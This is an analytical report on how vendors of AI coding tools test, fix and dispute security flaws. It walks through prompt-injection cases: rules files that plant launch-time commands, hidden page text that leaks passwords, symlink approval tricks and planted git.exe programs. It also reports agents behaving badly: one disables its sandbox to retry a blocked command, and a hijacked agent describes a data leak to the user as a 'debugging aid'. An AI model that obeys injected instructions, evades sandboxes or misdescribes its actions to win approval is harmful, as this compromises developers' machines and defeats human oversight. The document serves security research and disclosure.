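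The restrictions can also apply to the vendor. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic used another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found that the draft covered two observations by outside partners only in general terms. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' approval to describe them and considered them less worrying than the sandbox incident. It had also told Mythos 5 that it did not want to publish competitively sensitive information. These are ordinary commercial reasons, but they mean readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of what was serious.

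Flaws become public when somebody finds them after release, which distorts comparisons between vendors. If a company finds ten flaws before launch and fixes them all, the public record shows nothing, just as it would for a company that never looked. A popular product that attracts many researchers can easily look worse than an obscure one. The published cases are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes vendors miss, but they can't show what share of mistakes vendors catch before release.

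### What the law requires

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law that requires a vendor to test a coding tool's security before selling it. The EU will have one from December 11, 2027, when the main duties of its Cyber Resilience Act begin to apply. The Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. It should cover editors and command-line agents that vendors sell for installation on developers' computers. Free open-source tools that nobody offers commercially are exempt.

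Under the Act, a maker has to assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and test its security regularly. For most products the maker can do the assessment itself, and coding tools are not among the categories that face stricter checks. The maker must keep its test reports for the authorities but need not publish them, so the Act may improve testing without adding much to the public record.

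The rule on known flaws could be awkward for vendors of coding agents. Google launched Antigravity with a public list of known issues. A vendor that did the same in 2028 might have to explain why its product was fit for sale. It could argue that prompt injection has no complete fix and that it had reduced the risk as far as was reasonable. Regulators have not yet settled how the rule applies to a weakness that every product of this kind shares.

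Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product. A researcher's harmless demonstration does not trigger this duty, so the rule would not have covered most of the cases in the published research.

Other laws apply to the companies that develop the models. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These deal mainly with severe risks from the most powerful models, such as help with making weapons. A developer could comply with them without checking what its coding tool does with a hostile project.

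### Launching early or testing first

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment. It argues that laboratory tests cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so developers need to learn from real use. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its bounty programme, which it says helps it continuously improve security "as our products reach a wider audience".

The results for prompt injection support this view up to a point. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in coding in February, but by September a stronger attacker got past the newer Opus 5 in 91% of attempts. A vendor that waited for a clean result would probably never launch. Outsiders also have more time and more varied ideas than any in-house team.

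The US cybersecurity agency CISA has argued since 2023 that software makers should build security in from the start, because relying on later patches leaves customers at risk until they install them. John Cranney of Secure Code Warrior told Lazzaro that vendors were adding features rapidly and that every new input to a coding agent gave attackers another possible route. Developers can't make up for a check the vendor skipped if they aren't watching the agent, and PromptArmor, a security firm that studied Antigravity, pointed out that Antigravity's design encourages people to run several agents in the background.

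The case for testing before release is strongest for flaws in how a tool handles project settings, files and plugins. These flaws are repeatable and often already known from other editors, so vendors can easily check for them before launch. An automatic check before each release would probably have caught the Git flaw that came back in Claude Code after Anthropic had fixed it. Launching early is easier to defend when the risk is prompt injection, provided the sandbox and approval rules can contain an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. Vendors can test those barriers before release too, by assuming that an injection has already succeeded.

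## What happened to the first reports about Google's Antigravity?

At least five researchers or firms examined Antigravity in the week after its launch, and several published Google's replies along with their findings. Google rejected most of these early reports, saying it already knew about the issues. Over the next few months it accepted, fixed and paid for several others. Mindgard's report is the most disputed, because Google closed it, reopened it within hours and never publicly stated the outcome.

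### The flaw Mindgard reported

Antigravity loads a project's rules file with every message the developer sends, and its system prompt requires the model to follow those rules without exception. Mindgard wrote a rules file that made the agent replace an Antigravity settings file that applies to every project on the computer. Any message could trigger this, and the test used a simple greeting.

The settings file can name programs for Antigravity to start. According to Mindgard, the editor reads the file at every launch, before the developer has opened a project or decided whether to trust one. If a developer trusted a hostile project once, Antigravity would therefore run the attacker's command in every later session, even in other projects. Reinstalling didn't help because the file stayed in the user's personal folder, so the user had to find it and delete it by hand.

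The strictest settings failed for more than one reason. Turning off automatic commands had no effect because that setting covers only terminal commands, and the agent had edited a file. Another setting should have kept the agent from writing outside the project, but Antigravity did not enforce it. Requiring the developer to review the agent's work also failed, though Mindgard doesn't explain why. When the planted command ran, the editor started it, so the agent's approval settings no longer mattered.

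Mindgard also published the model's reasoning from the test. The hostile rule conflicted with the way Antigravity's editing tool works, and the model went back and forth over the conflict at length before it obeyed. The published text never mentions that the rule might be an attack. This was one run of a 2025 model, but it shows that little protection remained once the settings had failed.

### From launch to publication

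Mindgard reported the flaw to Google's bounty programme on Wednesday, November 19, 2025, the day after the launch. Google replied on Thursday that it was investigating.

On Friday, November 21, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but said in the accompanying message that it already knew about the issue and had put it on a public list of known issues. These explanations don't fit together well, because a vendor has no reason to fix behaviour it intended. Google had said publicly that it was working on fixes for the known issues, as Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red recorded. Mindgard replied the same day, saying that the list did not cover its flaw, and Google reopened the report.

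On November 25, Mindgard published its findings after noticing that Google had reworded the list. Late that day, Google asked which review setting Mindgard had used. It then wrote that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google initially thought the flaw was not severe enough for a reward, but a panel would look at it again at its next meeting.

Mindgard's post overstated the case by calling the flaw "deliberately unmitigated by Google", since Google had reopened the report four days earlier and had not yet reached a new decision. The Forbes headline that Mindgard's investor .406 Ventures reposted on November 26 also went too far in saying the tool had been "hacked", because Mindgard had attacked only its own copy. Mishra reported in *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* that Google responded by inviting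 researchers to send in flaws and saying it would post issues publicly while it fixed them.

The public record of Mindgard's report ends there, and it doesn't include the product team's decision or the panel's. Mindgard's formal notice lists no fix and no CVE. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, also records no fix. The only hint of a repair is in Digital Magazin's *Google Antigravity* (2026), which states that a patch was in progress in December 2025 and that Google had given no date for it. This is weak evidence, because the article names no source and confuses the rules file with the settings file. Google may well have fixed the flaw without announcing it. Repeating Mindgard's demonstration on a current version would show whether the flaw is still there.

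### Did Google's list cover the flaw?

The list had two entries. One warned that instructions hidden in source code or other content could lead the agent to send the user's files to an outsider. The other warned that such instructions could make the agent run commands. Google limited the second warning to installations that allowed automatic commands, and asked people to report the problem if it occurred with automatic commands off. A Hacker News discussion copied on Brian Lovin's site quotes parts of both entries in the same words as Mindgard, so readers don't have to rely on Mindgard for the text.

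Mindgard argued that the flaw it reported was not prompt injection, because Antigravity treats a project's rules file as a legitimate source of instructions. In Mindgard's view, the agent was working as designed, and the fault was that a rules file could lead to a change in global settings and leave a command behind.

Google has the better argument about the cause. Both entries describe untrusted input in "source code, or any other processed content", which includes a rules file written by a stranger, whatever priority Antigravity gives it. Mindgard's own wording from a week earlier also supports Google. Its notice about the coding agent Cline described code execution "via prompt injection", and one of its Cline attacks also relied on a rules file.

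Mindgard is right about the effect, though, which matters more in judging whether Google should have closed the report. The entry on data leaks does not mention planting a command that runs at every launch. The entry on code execution does not apply when automatic commands are off, as they were in Mindgard's test. Google had in effect asked for this report, so closing it was a mistake by the wording of its own list.

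Antigravity's AI features did not work unless the developer agreed to trust the project, so that agreement would have been a weak defense for Google. The trust dialog also warned only that the agent might leak or lose data, not that a project could affect every later session.

Mindgard complained that Google had changed the list "in stealth". The old text described leaks through formatted text in the chat, and the new text added leaks through the agent's tools and "by other means". Neither addition concerns running commands, so even the new list does not cover Mindgard's flaw, and the change is poor evidence that Google was trying to exclude the report. The additions fit the leaks that other researchers found that week much better. Mindgard's complaint about the lack of notice is still fair, because Google uses the list to reject reports and researchers need to know what it said on the day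 they reported.

A setting meant to forbid writing outside the project did not work, and the argument over the name "prompt injection" obscured this simpler problem. Google cannot fully prevent a model from following hostile text, but it can fix the setting. It could have accepted that part of the report as an ordinary bug and kept its position on the rest.

### The other first-week reports

Google built Antigravity on code from Windsurf, an earlier AI editor, after paying about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and when he checked Antigravity for them, they were still there.

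Rehberger described five problems. With the default settings, the agent could run an outsider's commands because the model decided which commands were safe. It obeyed instructions written in invisible characters. It used tools from connected MCP servers without asking the developer, and Antigravity had no option to make it ask. The last two problems were ways to leak files, by having the agent open a web address or by having the chat load an image. Unlike Mindgard, Rehberger did not publish the text of his attacks. He called the necessary repairs "relatively simple bug fixes".

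Rehberger's account also casts some doubt on the phrase "already known". He writes that Google began documenting the issues publicly only after researchers had started reporting them, and he guesses that the launch caught Google's security team off guard. Windsurf certainly knew about the flaws he found, but it is unclear whether the people who approved Antigravity's release did. Another researcher, who uses the name p1njc70r, also reported the image leak and received a similar answer.

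On launch day, Adam Swanda extracted part of Antigravity's system prompt within minutes. His findings appear in Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), a post on his blog. Antigravity put a special label on some messages to the model, and the system prompt included instructions to follow them strictly and not mention them to the user. Antigravity did not remove that label from web pages the agent read, so anyone who wrote a page could use it too. Swanda's injections sometimes worked without the label and worked every time with it.

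Swanda reported the problem on November 19, and the next day Google replied that the behaviour was intended. He pointed out that Google's entry described a somewhat different effect, but he accepted that Google might want to treat every harmful result of prompt injection as the same risk. Swanda's test attack was less serious than Mindgard's because it only created a file, and the user still had to accept the change.

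PromptArmor put its hostile text in an online guide to connecting business software, in type too small to notice. A developer who asked Antigravity's agent to follow the guide could lose passwords and private code. A default setting should have kept the agent away from the password file, but the agent got around it with a terminal command. It then sent the data out through Antigravity's built-in browser. The browser could visit only sites on an approved list, but the default list included a service where anybody can set up a page and record the data sent to it. PromptArmor also mentions three ways to leak data without the browser.

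PromptArmor did not report any of this privately, because Google had already acknowledged the risk of data leaks. Researchers could see from the list that a private report would earn them nothing, so they had one less reason to wait before publishing, which Google probably did not want.

Most of these findings matched the list. Rehberger's command attack needed automatic commands, and PromptArmor's attack was a data leak. The missing approval for MCP tools fits less well, since such a tool might delete or change data without leaking any. But the list grouped the findings by cause, which made separate, repairable mistakes look like one unsolved problem. Google could remove a label from web pages, take one site off a default list, and add an approval prompt for MCP tools without solving prompt injection in general.

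### What Google pays for in AI products

Google's bounty rules for AI are older than Antigravity. In its criteria for AI products, Google (2023) ruled out rewards for issues it already knew about and for harm that people could already do with other tools, such as finding a flaw in open-source software that a public scanner would also find.

Google's separate AI programme began in October 2025, before Antigravity existed, and its rewards depend on the effect of the flaw. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists up to $20,000 for "rogue actions" in the most important products, which include Google Search and the Gemini apps. It lists $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data and up to $5,000 for lesser problems such as helping a phishing attack. The other eligible products include AI Studio and Jules, Google's earlier coding agent.

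According to SecurityWeek, the programme excludes only "content-related" prompt injections, along with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. An injection that only makes a chatbot write something offensive would be excluded, but one with real consequences can still qualify. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to 30000* mentions one of Google's own examples, hidden instructions that make the AI unlock a smart lock in someone's home. By that standard, an injection that plants a command on a developer's computer should be eligible.

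A report can meet this standard and still earn nothing, because Google pays only for the first report of a flaw. Google also told Mindgard that it checks with the product team whether a flaw is "already known internally". A researcher can therefore be the first outsider to find a flaw and still go unpaid because an employee had already noted it, in a record the researcher can't see. The public list of known issues is fairer because a researcher can read it before spending a week on a report, but only if Google applies the list as written, which it did not do when it first closed Mindgard's report.

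Google's staff also sometimes misread reports. When Lumia's researchers reported the bug that kept a part of Antigravity from starting on Windows, Google sent them to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. Magid and Kupchik suspect the staff thought they were asking about their own code.

### Why Pillar Security's report went differently

Pillar Security reported a flaw in Antigravity's file search on January 7, 2026, seven weeks after the launch. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, gives the dates. Google accepted the report after 17 days and marked the flaw as fixed on February 28, 52 days after the report. It awarded a bounty on March 26, and Pillar published on April 20. (CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) puts the report on January 6.)

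Antigravity's search tool passed the agent's search text to a separate program without checking it. That program could read certain text as an option instead of a search term, and one of its options runs the files that the search finds. The agent could also create files in the project, so hostile instructions could make it write a script and then run it through a search. This is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection, and programmers have known how to prevent it for decades.

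By this time Antigravity had a Secure Mode, which cut off the network, blocked writing outside the project and ran commands in a sandbox. Secure Mode did not stop the attack because Antigravity treated file search as a built-in tool rather than a command, and ran it before applying Secure Mode's limits.

Mindgard had also beaten the strictest settings, so that does not explain why Google paid Pillar. Mindgard's attack even had a worse effect, because the planted command ran again at every launch. Pillar also didn't begin with better proof that an outsider could exploit the flaw. In its first demonstration, the tester gave the agent the hostile instructions directly, although Pillar explained that they could also come from a comment in a downloaded file.

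Pillar's patience does not explain the outcome either. Google closed Mindgard's report before Mindgard had published anything, so publication cannot have caused the refusal. Timing may have mattered more, because in November Google's staff had a new product, many similar reports and a ready-made list for sorting them. By January they had two more months of experience.

The most likely explanation is that Pillar's report identified a specific error that Google could correct. Lisichkin named the unchecked search text and the missing separation between options and search terms, and prompt injection was only the way to reach them. Other reports that Google rewarded were similar. *RCE in Google Antigravity*, by the Hacktron researcher sudi, describes a race to find the first serious bug whenever a new AI tool comes out. sudi examined the built-in browser and the helper program that handles the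 model, and earned $10,000 for a code execution flaw. Magid and Kupchik earned their bounty for another plain error, an exposed login token.

| Report | What an outsider could do | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | run a command at every launch | closed the report, reopened it, filed a bug; no published outcome |
| Embrace The Red | run commands, leak files | put command execution and data leaks on its known-issues list |
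| Deadbits | pass off a web page's text as a message from Antigravity | closed it as intended behaviour |
| PromptArmor | steal passwords and code | had already listed the risk; received no private report |
| Magid and Kupchik, token on the victim's own machine | use the model as the victim | dismissed it because the attacker needs access to the machine |
| Magid and Kupchik, token exposed to the network | use the model as the victim | fixed it and paid a bounty, without a CVE |
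| sudi | run code | paid $10,000 |
| Lisichkin | run code despite Secure Mode | fixed it and paid a bounty |

Mindgard's report described a model obeying hostile text, which Google regarded as a known issue, and a setting that did not work, which Google could fix. Google classified the report by the first problem. Mindgard may have made this more likely by arguing over whether the attack counted as prompt injection, when its clearest evidence was the failed setting.

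### The known issues months later

CovertSwarm's *When Your IDE Becomes An Insider* describes a retest of Antigravity about two months after its launch. A comment in a program sent the agent to a second file, whose instructions made it run a command. Documentation on an outside site made the agent send passwords to CovertSwarm's server. CovertSwarm sells security testing, and it relied on the setting that lets the model decide which commands are safe, so these results do not show that Google had left everything unchanged, but they do show that both entries on the list of known issues still described the product.

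In June 2026, seven months after the launch, the image leak still worked. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) hid instructions in a part of a web page that readers do not normally look at, and Antigravity leaked a secret key by displaying an image. This time the agent asked for permission first, but it described the action as making a debugging aid, which sounded harmless, and did not show the command or the address that would receive the data. The user approved the request.

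Odson and Morris concede that such leaks are familiar and that vendors have begun to classify them as expected behaviour. They think vendors accept this partly because a person still approves the agent's actions. Their test undermines that reasoning, because the user answered a question that the hijacked agent had written. They propose that the approval prompt show the actual command and its destination, which Google could build without changing the model.

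## Why do vendors reject reports that researchers call serious?

Vendors that reject a report often agree that the attack works. Google, for example, closed Mindgard's Antigravity report without disputing the demonstration. Vendors and researchers usually disagree about the threat model, meaning which attackers and situations the product has to withstand. For coding tools, they mostly disagree about which risks developers accept when they open a project or agree to trust it. If the project is malicious, the vendor may hold the developer responsible, while the researcher considers the result a failure of the tool.

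In 2026 several vendors received nearly the same reports and gave different answers, so it is possible to compare their reasoning.

### An approval prompt that named the wrong file

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, began when Wiz researcher Maor Dokhanian was trying out AI coding tools and wondered how they would handle a symbolic link. A hostile project can contain a link that looks like an ordinary settings file but points to a file elsewhere on the computer, such as the list of keys that allow login. If the project's instructions ask the agent to update the settings, the agent changes the other file, and the attacker may then be able to log in without a password.

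Dokhanian found some form of this flaw in all six tools he tested. Cursor and Antigravity asked the developer to approve the change but displayed the harmless name instead of the real target. Amazon Q Developer changed the file and only then offered an "Undo" button. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a settings file for the developer's command line, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name.

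| Tool | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's answer | Position on July 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | March 5 | accepted, with a CVE | fixed May 27 |
| Antigravity (Google) | February 26 | accepted, CVE under consideration | fixed May 22 |
| Cursor | February 27 | accepted, with a CVE | fixed in version 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | February 14 | rejected the next day | later versions show a warning |
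| Augment | February 12 and 14 | acknowledged February 24 | no fix announced |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | March 2 | acknowledged June 23 | no fix announced |

ITPro reported that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical, and that there was no sign anyone had used it in a real attack.

Anthropic replied that the flaw fell outside its threat model because the developer had confirmed that they trusted the folder before the session began, and had then approved the edit. Wiz accepted that this position was coherent, but argued that a person cannot meaningfully approve a change if the prompt names the wrong file.

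Wiz also said that a majority of the vendors had treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six had, and one of those is Google, which owns Wiz. The number of vendors that fixed the flaw doesn't settle whether it is a vulnerability.

The better argument against Anthropic is that Claude Code asks for approval even inside folders the developer has already trusted, which would be unnecessary if trusting a folder covered everything that happened in it. The prompt is therefore a separate barrier, and it can't work if it names the wrong file. A vendor could also easily look up where a link leads before displaying the prompt.

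Anthropic did change Claude Code to follow the link and warn the user before changing a sensitive file, but the date is in dispute. Wiz found this behavior in versions 2.1.173 and later. On July 7 Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning after an internal review, in version 2.1.32, which was released on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Both accounts could be true if the first warning missed the case that Wiz tested. If the warning was already in the product, though, it is odd that Anthropic told Wiz in February that the problem was outside its threat model and did not mention the change.

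Dokhanian told IT Brew, in *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks*, that vendors racing each other sometimes lose sight of basic problems. That seems a fair criticism of all six, since the symbolic link trick is so old.

### Four answers about planted programs

Windows has a similar old problem. When one program starts another by name, without its full location, Windows may look in the current folder before the system's own folders. If a coding tool starts a helper program this way from inside a project, a hostile program with the same name can run in its place. The Hacker News recalled that a tool that stores passwords for Git had the same weakness in 2020, and that its makers fixed the flaw and gave it a CVE.

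*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes how four vendors answered reports of this weakness, which the three Cymulate researchers sent between January and March.

GitHub's answer was the most favourable. Several engineers at Microsoft reviewed the report before passing it to GitHub's bounty programme, which accepted it and paid. GitHub then cut the severity rating to low and closed the report, adding that it might not change the behaviour immediately. It doesn't publish low-severity reports, so its customers would not have heard about the flaw from GitHub. The low rating is hard to understand, because in Copilot's command-line tool the planted program ran before the trust prompt appeared, when the developer had not yet agreed to anything.

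After a long exchange, Google agreed that the report about Gemini CLI was valid. It had not released a patch by June 4, when Kalendarov and colleagues last updated their account.

OpenAI closed the report about the Codex desktop app as not applicable, reasoning that an attacker who can replace the Git program remotely already has access to the system. That would be true if the attack replaced the copy of Git installed on the computer, but this attack adds a new file to a project that the developer then downloads. Cymulate explained the difference, but OpenAI reviewed the report again and kept its decision.

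Cursor closed the report about its command-line tool after eight days, saying that findings requiring a malicious program "lack an attack vector". Cymulate had described one, in which hidden instructions could lead the agent itself to put the program in the project. Cursor did not reply to Cymulate's rebuttal.

Amazon received a related report about Kiro, its AI code editor. Hidden instructions could make the agent change a settings file so that a command ran the next time the developer opened the project. Kiro asked the developer to trust a project only once, so it showed no new prompt when the settings changed later. Amazon could have argued, as Anthropic did, that the developer had trusted the folder. Instead it issued a CVE with a severity score of 8.8 and changed Kiro to require approval before the agent edits this kind of file, even in a trusted project.

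This comparison did not include Anthropic's tools, but Cymulate included Claude Code in a study later in June. *CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes a flaw in four coding tools that let an ordinary user of a shared Windows computer run commands as another user, even an administrator. Kalendarov and colleagues call Anthropic "the most responsible actor" among the four vendors. The victim had not opened or trusted a hostile project, so no vendor could reasonably blame the victim's choice. Anthropic's record fits this pattern fairly well, since it also fixed the two flaws Check Point found that took effect before the developer answered the trust prompt.

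### Mindgard's seven months with Cursor

The longest public dispute concerned the same weakness in Cursor's editor. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project folder. If it found a program there with the right name, Cursor ran it without asking, and did so again from time to time while the project stayed open. Mindgard showed this by renaming the Windows Calculator, after which several Calculator windows opened by themselves.

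Mindgard found the flaw on December 15, 2025 and emailed a report that day to Cursor's published address for security reports. Cursor's website promises an acknowledgement within five business days. Mindgard wrote again on December 18 and still heard nothing, so on January 13 Aaron Portnoy asked on LinkedIn whether anybody knew a contact at Cursor. A commenter mentioned Cursor's head of security, who replied two days later. An automatic system had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bounty programme on HackerOne, so the head of security sent the invitation by hand.

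Mindgard submitted the report again the same day. On January 16 it was told that the report was out of scope and "informative", a label for reports that need no action. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the attack and reopened the report that day. On January 20 HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details.

Mindgard asked for an update on February 16 and March 3 and got no reply. On March 17 it wrote directly to the head of security, and the next day HackerOne said it had contacted Cursor. On April 1 HackerOne confirmed that it had heard nothing from Cursor either. Mindgard told HackerOne on June 1 that it intended to publish. Two days later it received guidance on how to do so, and on July 14 it released the full details.

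Cursor was handling other reports during this time. On February 13 it published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which Novee had reported and Cursor had fixed. Three days later, Mindgard asked for an update and got no reply. On July 15, The Hacker News read all 33 of Cursor's published advisories and found none about the flaw Mindgard reported.

### Cursor's case for shared responsibility

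Cursor responded on its user forum the day after Mindgard published. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), the company says it shares responsibility for security with its customers, who decide which projects, prompts, outside content, MCP servers, rules and tools to bring into the editor, while Cursor gives them controls for managing the risk. Flaws that depend on something hostile already being present generally fall outside its bounty programme. For customers who work with suspicious projects, Cursor recommends workspace trust, which opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode and can be switched on by a company for all its staff.

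Cursor also argued that the practical risk was small because the attack worked only on Windows and only if the project contained a program with a specific name. Users of other systems are indeed safe from this attack, but the name requirement doesn't hinder attackers, because they choose what to name the program.

Cursor did accept blame for its silence. It said it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and was changing its process. Much of Mindgard's complaint was about communication. If Cursor had explained its decision in January, Mindgard could have disputed it or published much sooner.

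In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard accepts that vendors and customers can share responsibility, as cloud providers and their customers do, but only if customers can see the decisions they are expected to make. Developers often open unfamiliar projects to review a change or investigate a bug, and they expect to read the files without running them. Cursor ran the planted program without telling anybody. Mindgard also lists several other Git tools whose makers had treated the same weakness as theirs to fix, and had stopped the tools from looking for Git in the project folder.

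Mindgard has the stronger case here, because the developer only opened a folder. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told The Hacker News that Visual Studio Code, on which Cursor is based, does not behave this way. If he is right, Cursor introduced the risk.

Cursor hasn't applied its own principle consistently either. In July 2026 it fixed the flaw Manifold had reported in its command-line agent's trust prompt, but then closed the report as informative, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cursor said that the user would have to clone or open a hostile project, and that Manifold had not demonstrated a way around workspace trust. Manifold answered that cloning projects is what the product is for, and pointed to a 2025 Cursor flaw with the same precondition, for which Cursor had issued a CVE rated 8.8. Cursor also issued a CVE for the GhostApproval attack, which needed a hostile project and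 required the developer to click "Accept".

### Which release fixed the Cursor flaw?

Cursor's first statement did not name a fixed version or promise a change. But press outlets quoted a spokesperson as saying that Cursor had addressed the issue on July 13, the day before Mindgard published.

This left customers unsure whether they were safe. In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer wrote that their company's security team had paused use of Cursor and would not accept press reports as proof of a fix. Their test on a recent version suggested that the planted program no longer ran, even with workspace trust off. Cursor confirmed in the same thread that it had changed how the editor looks for Git.

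In August, Cursor updated its original statement to say that the editor now starts Git from a full path that it has checked and rejects any copy of Git inside the open folder. It told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. That version is safe from this attack, but Cursor does not say whether it was the first with the fix. The last version that Mindgard confirmed as vulnerable was 3.2.16, at the end of April, and the newest release when Mindgard published was 3.11. The August update does not mention the command-line tool that Cymulate tested.

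If the spokesperson's date is correct, Cursor had a fix before the details came out but didn't tell Mindgard, and at first didn't tell its customers either. A short message could have persuaded Mindgard to wait to publish until people had updated.

The flaw got its CVE from VulnCheck, a company that collects information about vulnerabilities, not from Cursor. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), published on July 17, rates the flaw 8.8. The product identifier in the record, which scanners can use to find affected computers, covers only version 3.2.16, so a scanner that relies on it would probably miss computers running other vulnerable versions. Cursor knows which versions had the flaw and could have listed them.

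### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web project or read a page. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. A page must not run commands on the computer, a file opened from the disk must not read the user's other files, and only the browser may set the address shown at the top. Forever Security tested whether the browsers in five coding tools followed these rules, and Help Net Security reports that each broke one. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, thinks the vendors loosened the rules to make the browsers more useful to the agent.

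In Cursor, a web page could get the agent to ask permission to run a hostile command, which a developer could approve with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not always work, because it depended on the model's behavior. In GitHub Copilot, a page could display a false address, so a fake login form appeared to be on GitHub's site. In Claude Desktop, Visual Studio Code and Codex, a local file could read other files on the computer, including login keys.

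The vendors' answers varied again:

| Tool | Answer to Forever | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | none | October 1, three weeks after the report |
| GitHub Copilot | not applicable, as Forever had not yet reported it | October 13 |
| Claude Desktop | declined, because of the trust prompt | apparently fixed by October 29 |
| Visual Studio Code | declined, because of the trust prompt | none by October 29 |
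| Codex | none since the report of July 27 | none by October 29 |

Cursor and GitHub fixed their products without any discussion with Forever, so a silent vendor is not necessarily ignoring a problem, but the researcher cannot tell whether it is.

Anthropic declined Forever's report of July 23 but accepted one that Noma filed the next day. Help Net Security covers both decisions but doesn't describe Noma's report, so Noma may have shown something Forever had not. If both reports described the same flaw, the decisions depended on who read each report or how the researchers wrote it.

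The trust argument is stronger here than in Cursor's Git case, because the developer had trusted the project and clicked a link to one of its files, and a program from the same project could also have read the whole disk. But people don't expect that risk when they open a page in a browser. Claude Desktop was also supposed to keep local pages inside the project folder even when the developer trusted the project, so the behaviour was a flaw by Anthropic's own rule, even though the developer had clicked the link.

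### Does a trust prompt protect anybody?

Weizman told Help Net Security that everybody clicks "Trust" because a coding tool is useless in a project otherwise, so the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

Much of the evidence suggests that AI coding tools push users to trust a project. Mindgard says that Cursor's restricted mode turns off the AI features, as refusing trust did in Antigravity. The security firm Adversa AI studied the command-line tools from Anthropic, Google, Cursor and GitHub. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that the trust dialog usually had "yes" selected in advance, so pressing Enter was enough to let the project start its own helper programs.

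In September 2025 the firm Oasis Security found that Cursor came with workspace trust off, so a project could run a command without a prompt as soon as somebody opened its folder (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Mindgard, workspace trust was still off by default in July 2026. Cursor recommended the setting in response to Mindgard's report, but most users probably did not have it turned on.

A developer's decision to trust a folder can also become outdated. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could keep trusting a folder after its settings had changed. Somebody who joined the project later, or who had taken over a member's account, could add settings the developer had never seen. Mindgard proposes tying trust to the settings' content, so that the tool asks again when they change. This would add prompts, but only when a project gains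 something new that could run a command.

Even so, "zero protection" is an exaggeration. A developer who only wants to read an unfamiliar project can decline and still read it. Several fixes for the flaws in Claude Code and Cursor made the tool wait for the developer's answer, which protects anyone who says no. It is unclear how many people do, since Weizman gives no figures. The vendors could measure this, and the numbers would be particularly useful if they separated a developer's own projects from those downloaded from strangers.

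Vendors also have a stronger case than researchers usually acknowledge. Developers mostly open a project to run it, and its tests and installation scripts have the developer's permissions whether a person or an agent starts them. To prevent all harm from a hostile project, a tool would have to tell hostile code from ordinary code, which no tool can do reliably, as Zhu and colleagues' tests of Codex illustrate. A vendor that paid for every such case would face an endless supply of them, and the developer is often better placed to judge where the project came from.

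This reasoning covers code that the developer has decided to run. It doesn't cover a program that starts when the developer opens a folder, or before the trust prompt appears, because the developer hasn't decided anything yet. It also doesn't cover an approval prompt that misdescribes the action. Vendors can prevent all of these without judging whether the code is hostile. Harder cases arise when an agent in a trusted project follows hidden instructions and changes a file that another program will run. The developer has trusted the project but hasn't agreed to that change. Amazon's approach to Kiro seems the most sensible of those vendors have tried, because the agent can edit ordinary files freely and has to ask only about the few that can cause a program to run.

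### What the vendors' written rules cover

Bounty rules decide which reports earn money. Researchers often learn from these rules which reports a vendor will accept, and this differs between vendors.

| Vendor | Stated rule or practice | Consequence for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | users who let Claude Code edit files without asking are responsible if other software runs those files | not a flaw |
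| Cursor | attacks that need hostile content in the project generally fall outside the bounty | usually no reward |
| Google, for Antigravity at launch | commands run through prompt injection were a known issue if automatic commands were on | worth reporting only with them off |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | a prompt injection must work at least half the time | unreliable attacks do not qualify |
| GitHub | does not publish reports of low severity | customers may never hear of the flaw |

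Cursor's rule is the broadest. Its list of customer responsibilities covers most of the ways an outsider can reach a coding agent. Taken literally, the rule would exclude nearly every flaw that depends on prompt injection, including some for which Cursor has issued CVEs. The word "generally" lets Cursor make exceptions, but researchers can't tell in advance when it will.

Anthropic's rules of May 2026 are more specific, applying the exclusion to one named mode, auto-accept-edits, which the user has to turn on. This is easier to defend than Cursor's rule because the user has chosen the risk. But the same reasoning could exclude most of the sandbox escapes that Pillar Security found. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would apply the exclusion to auto mode, which most users get by default.

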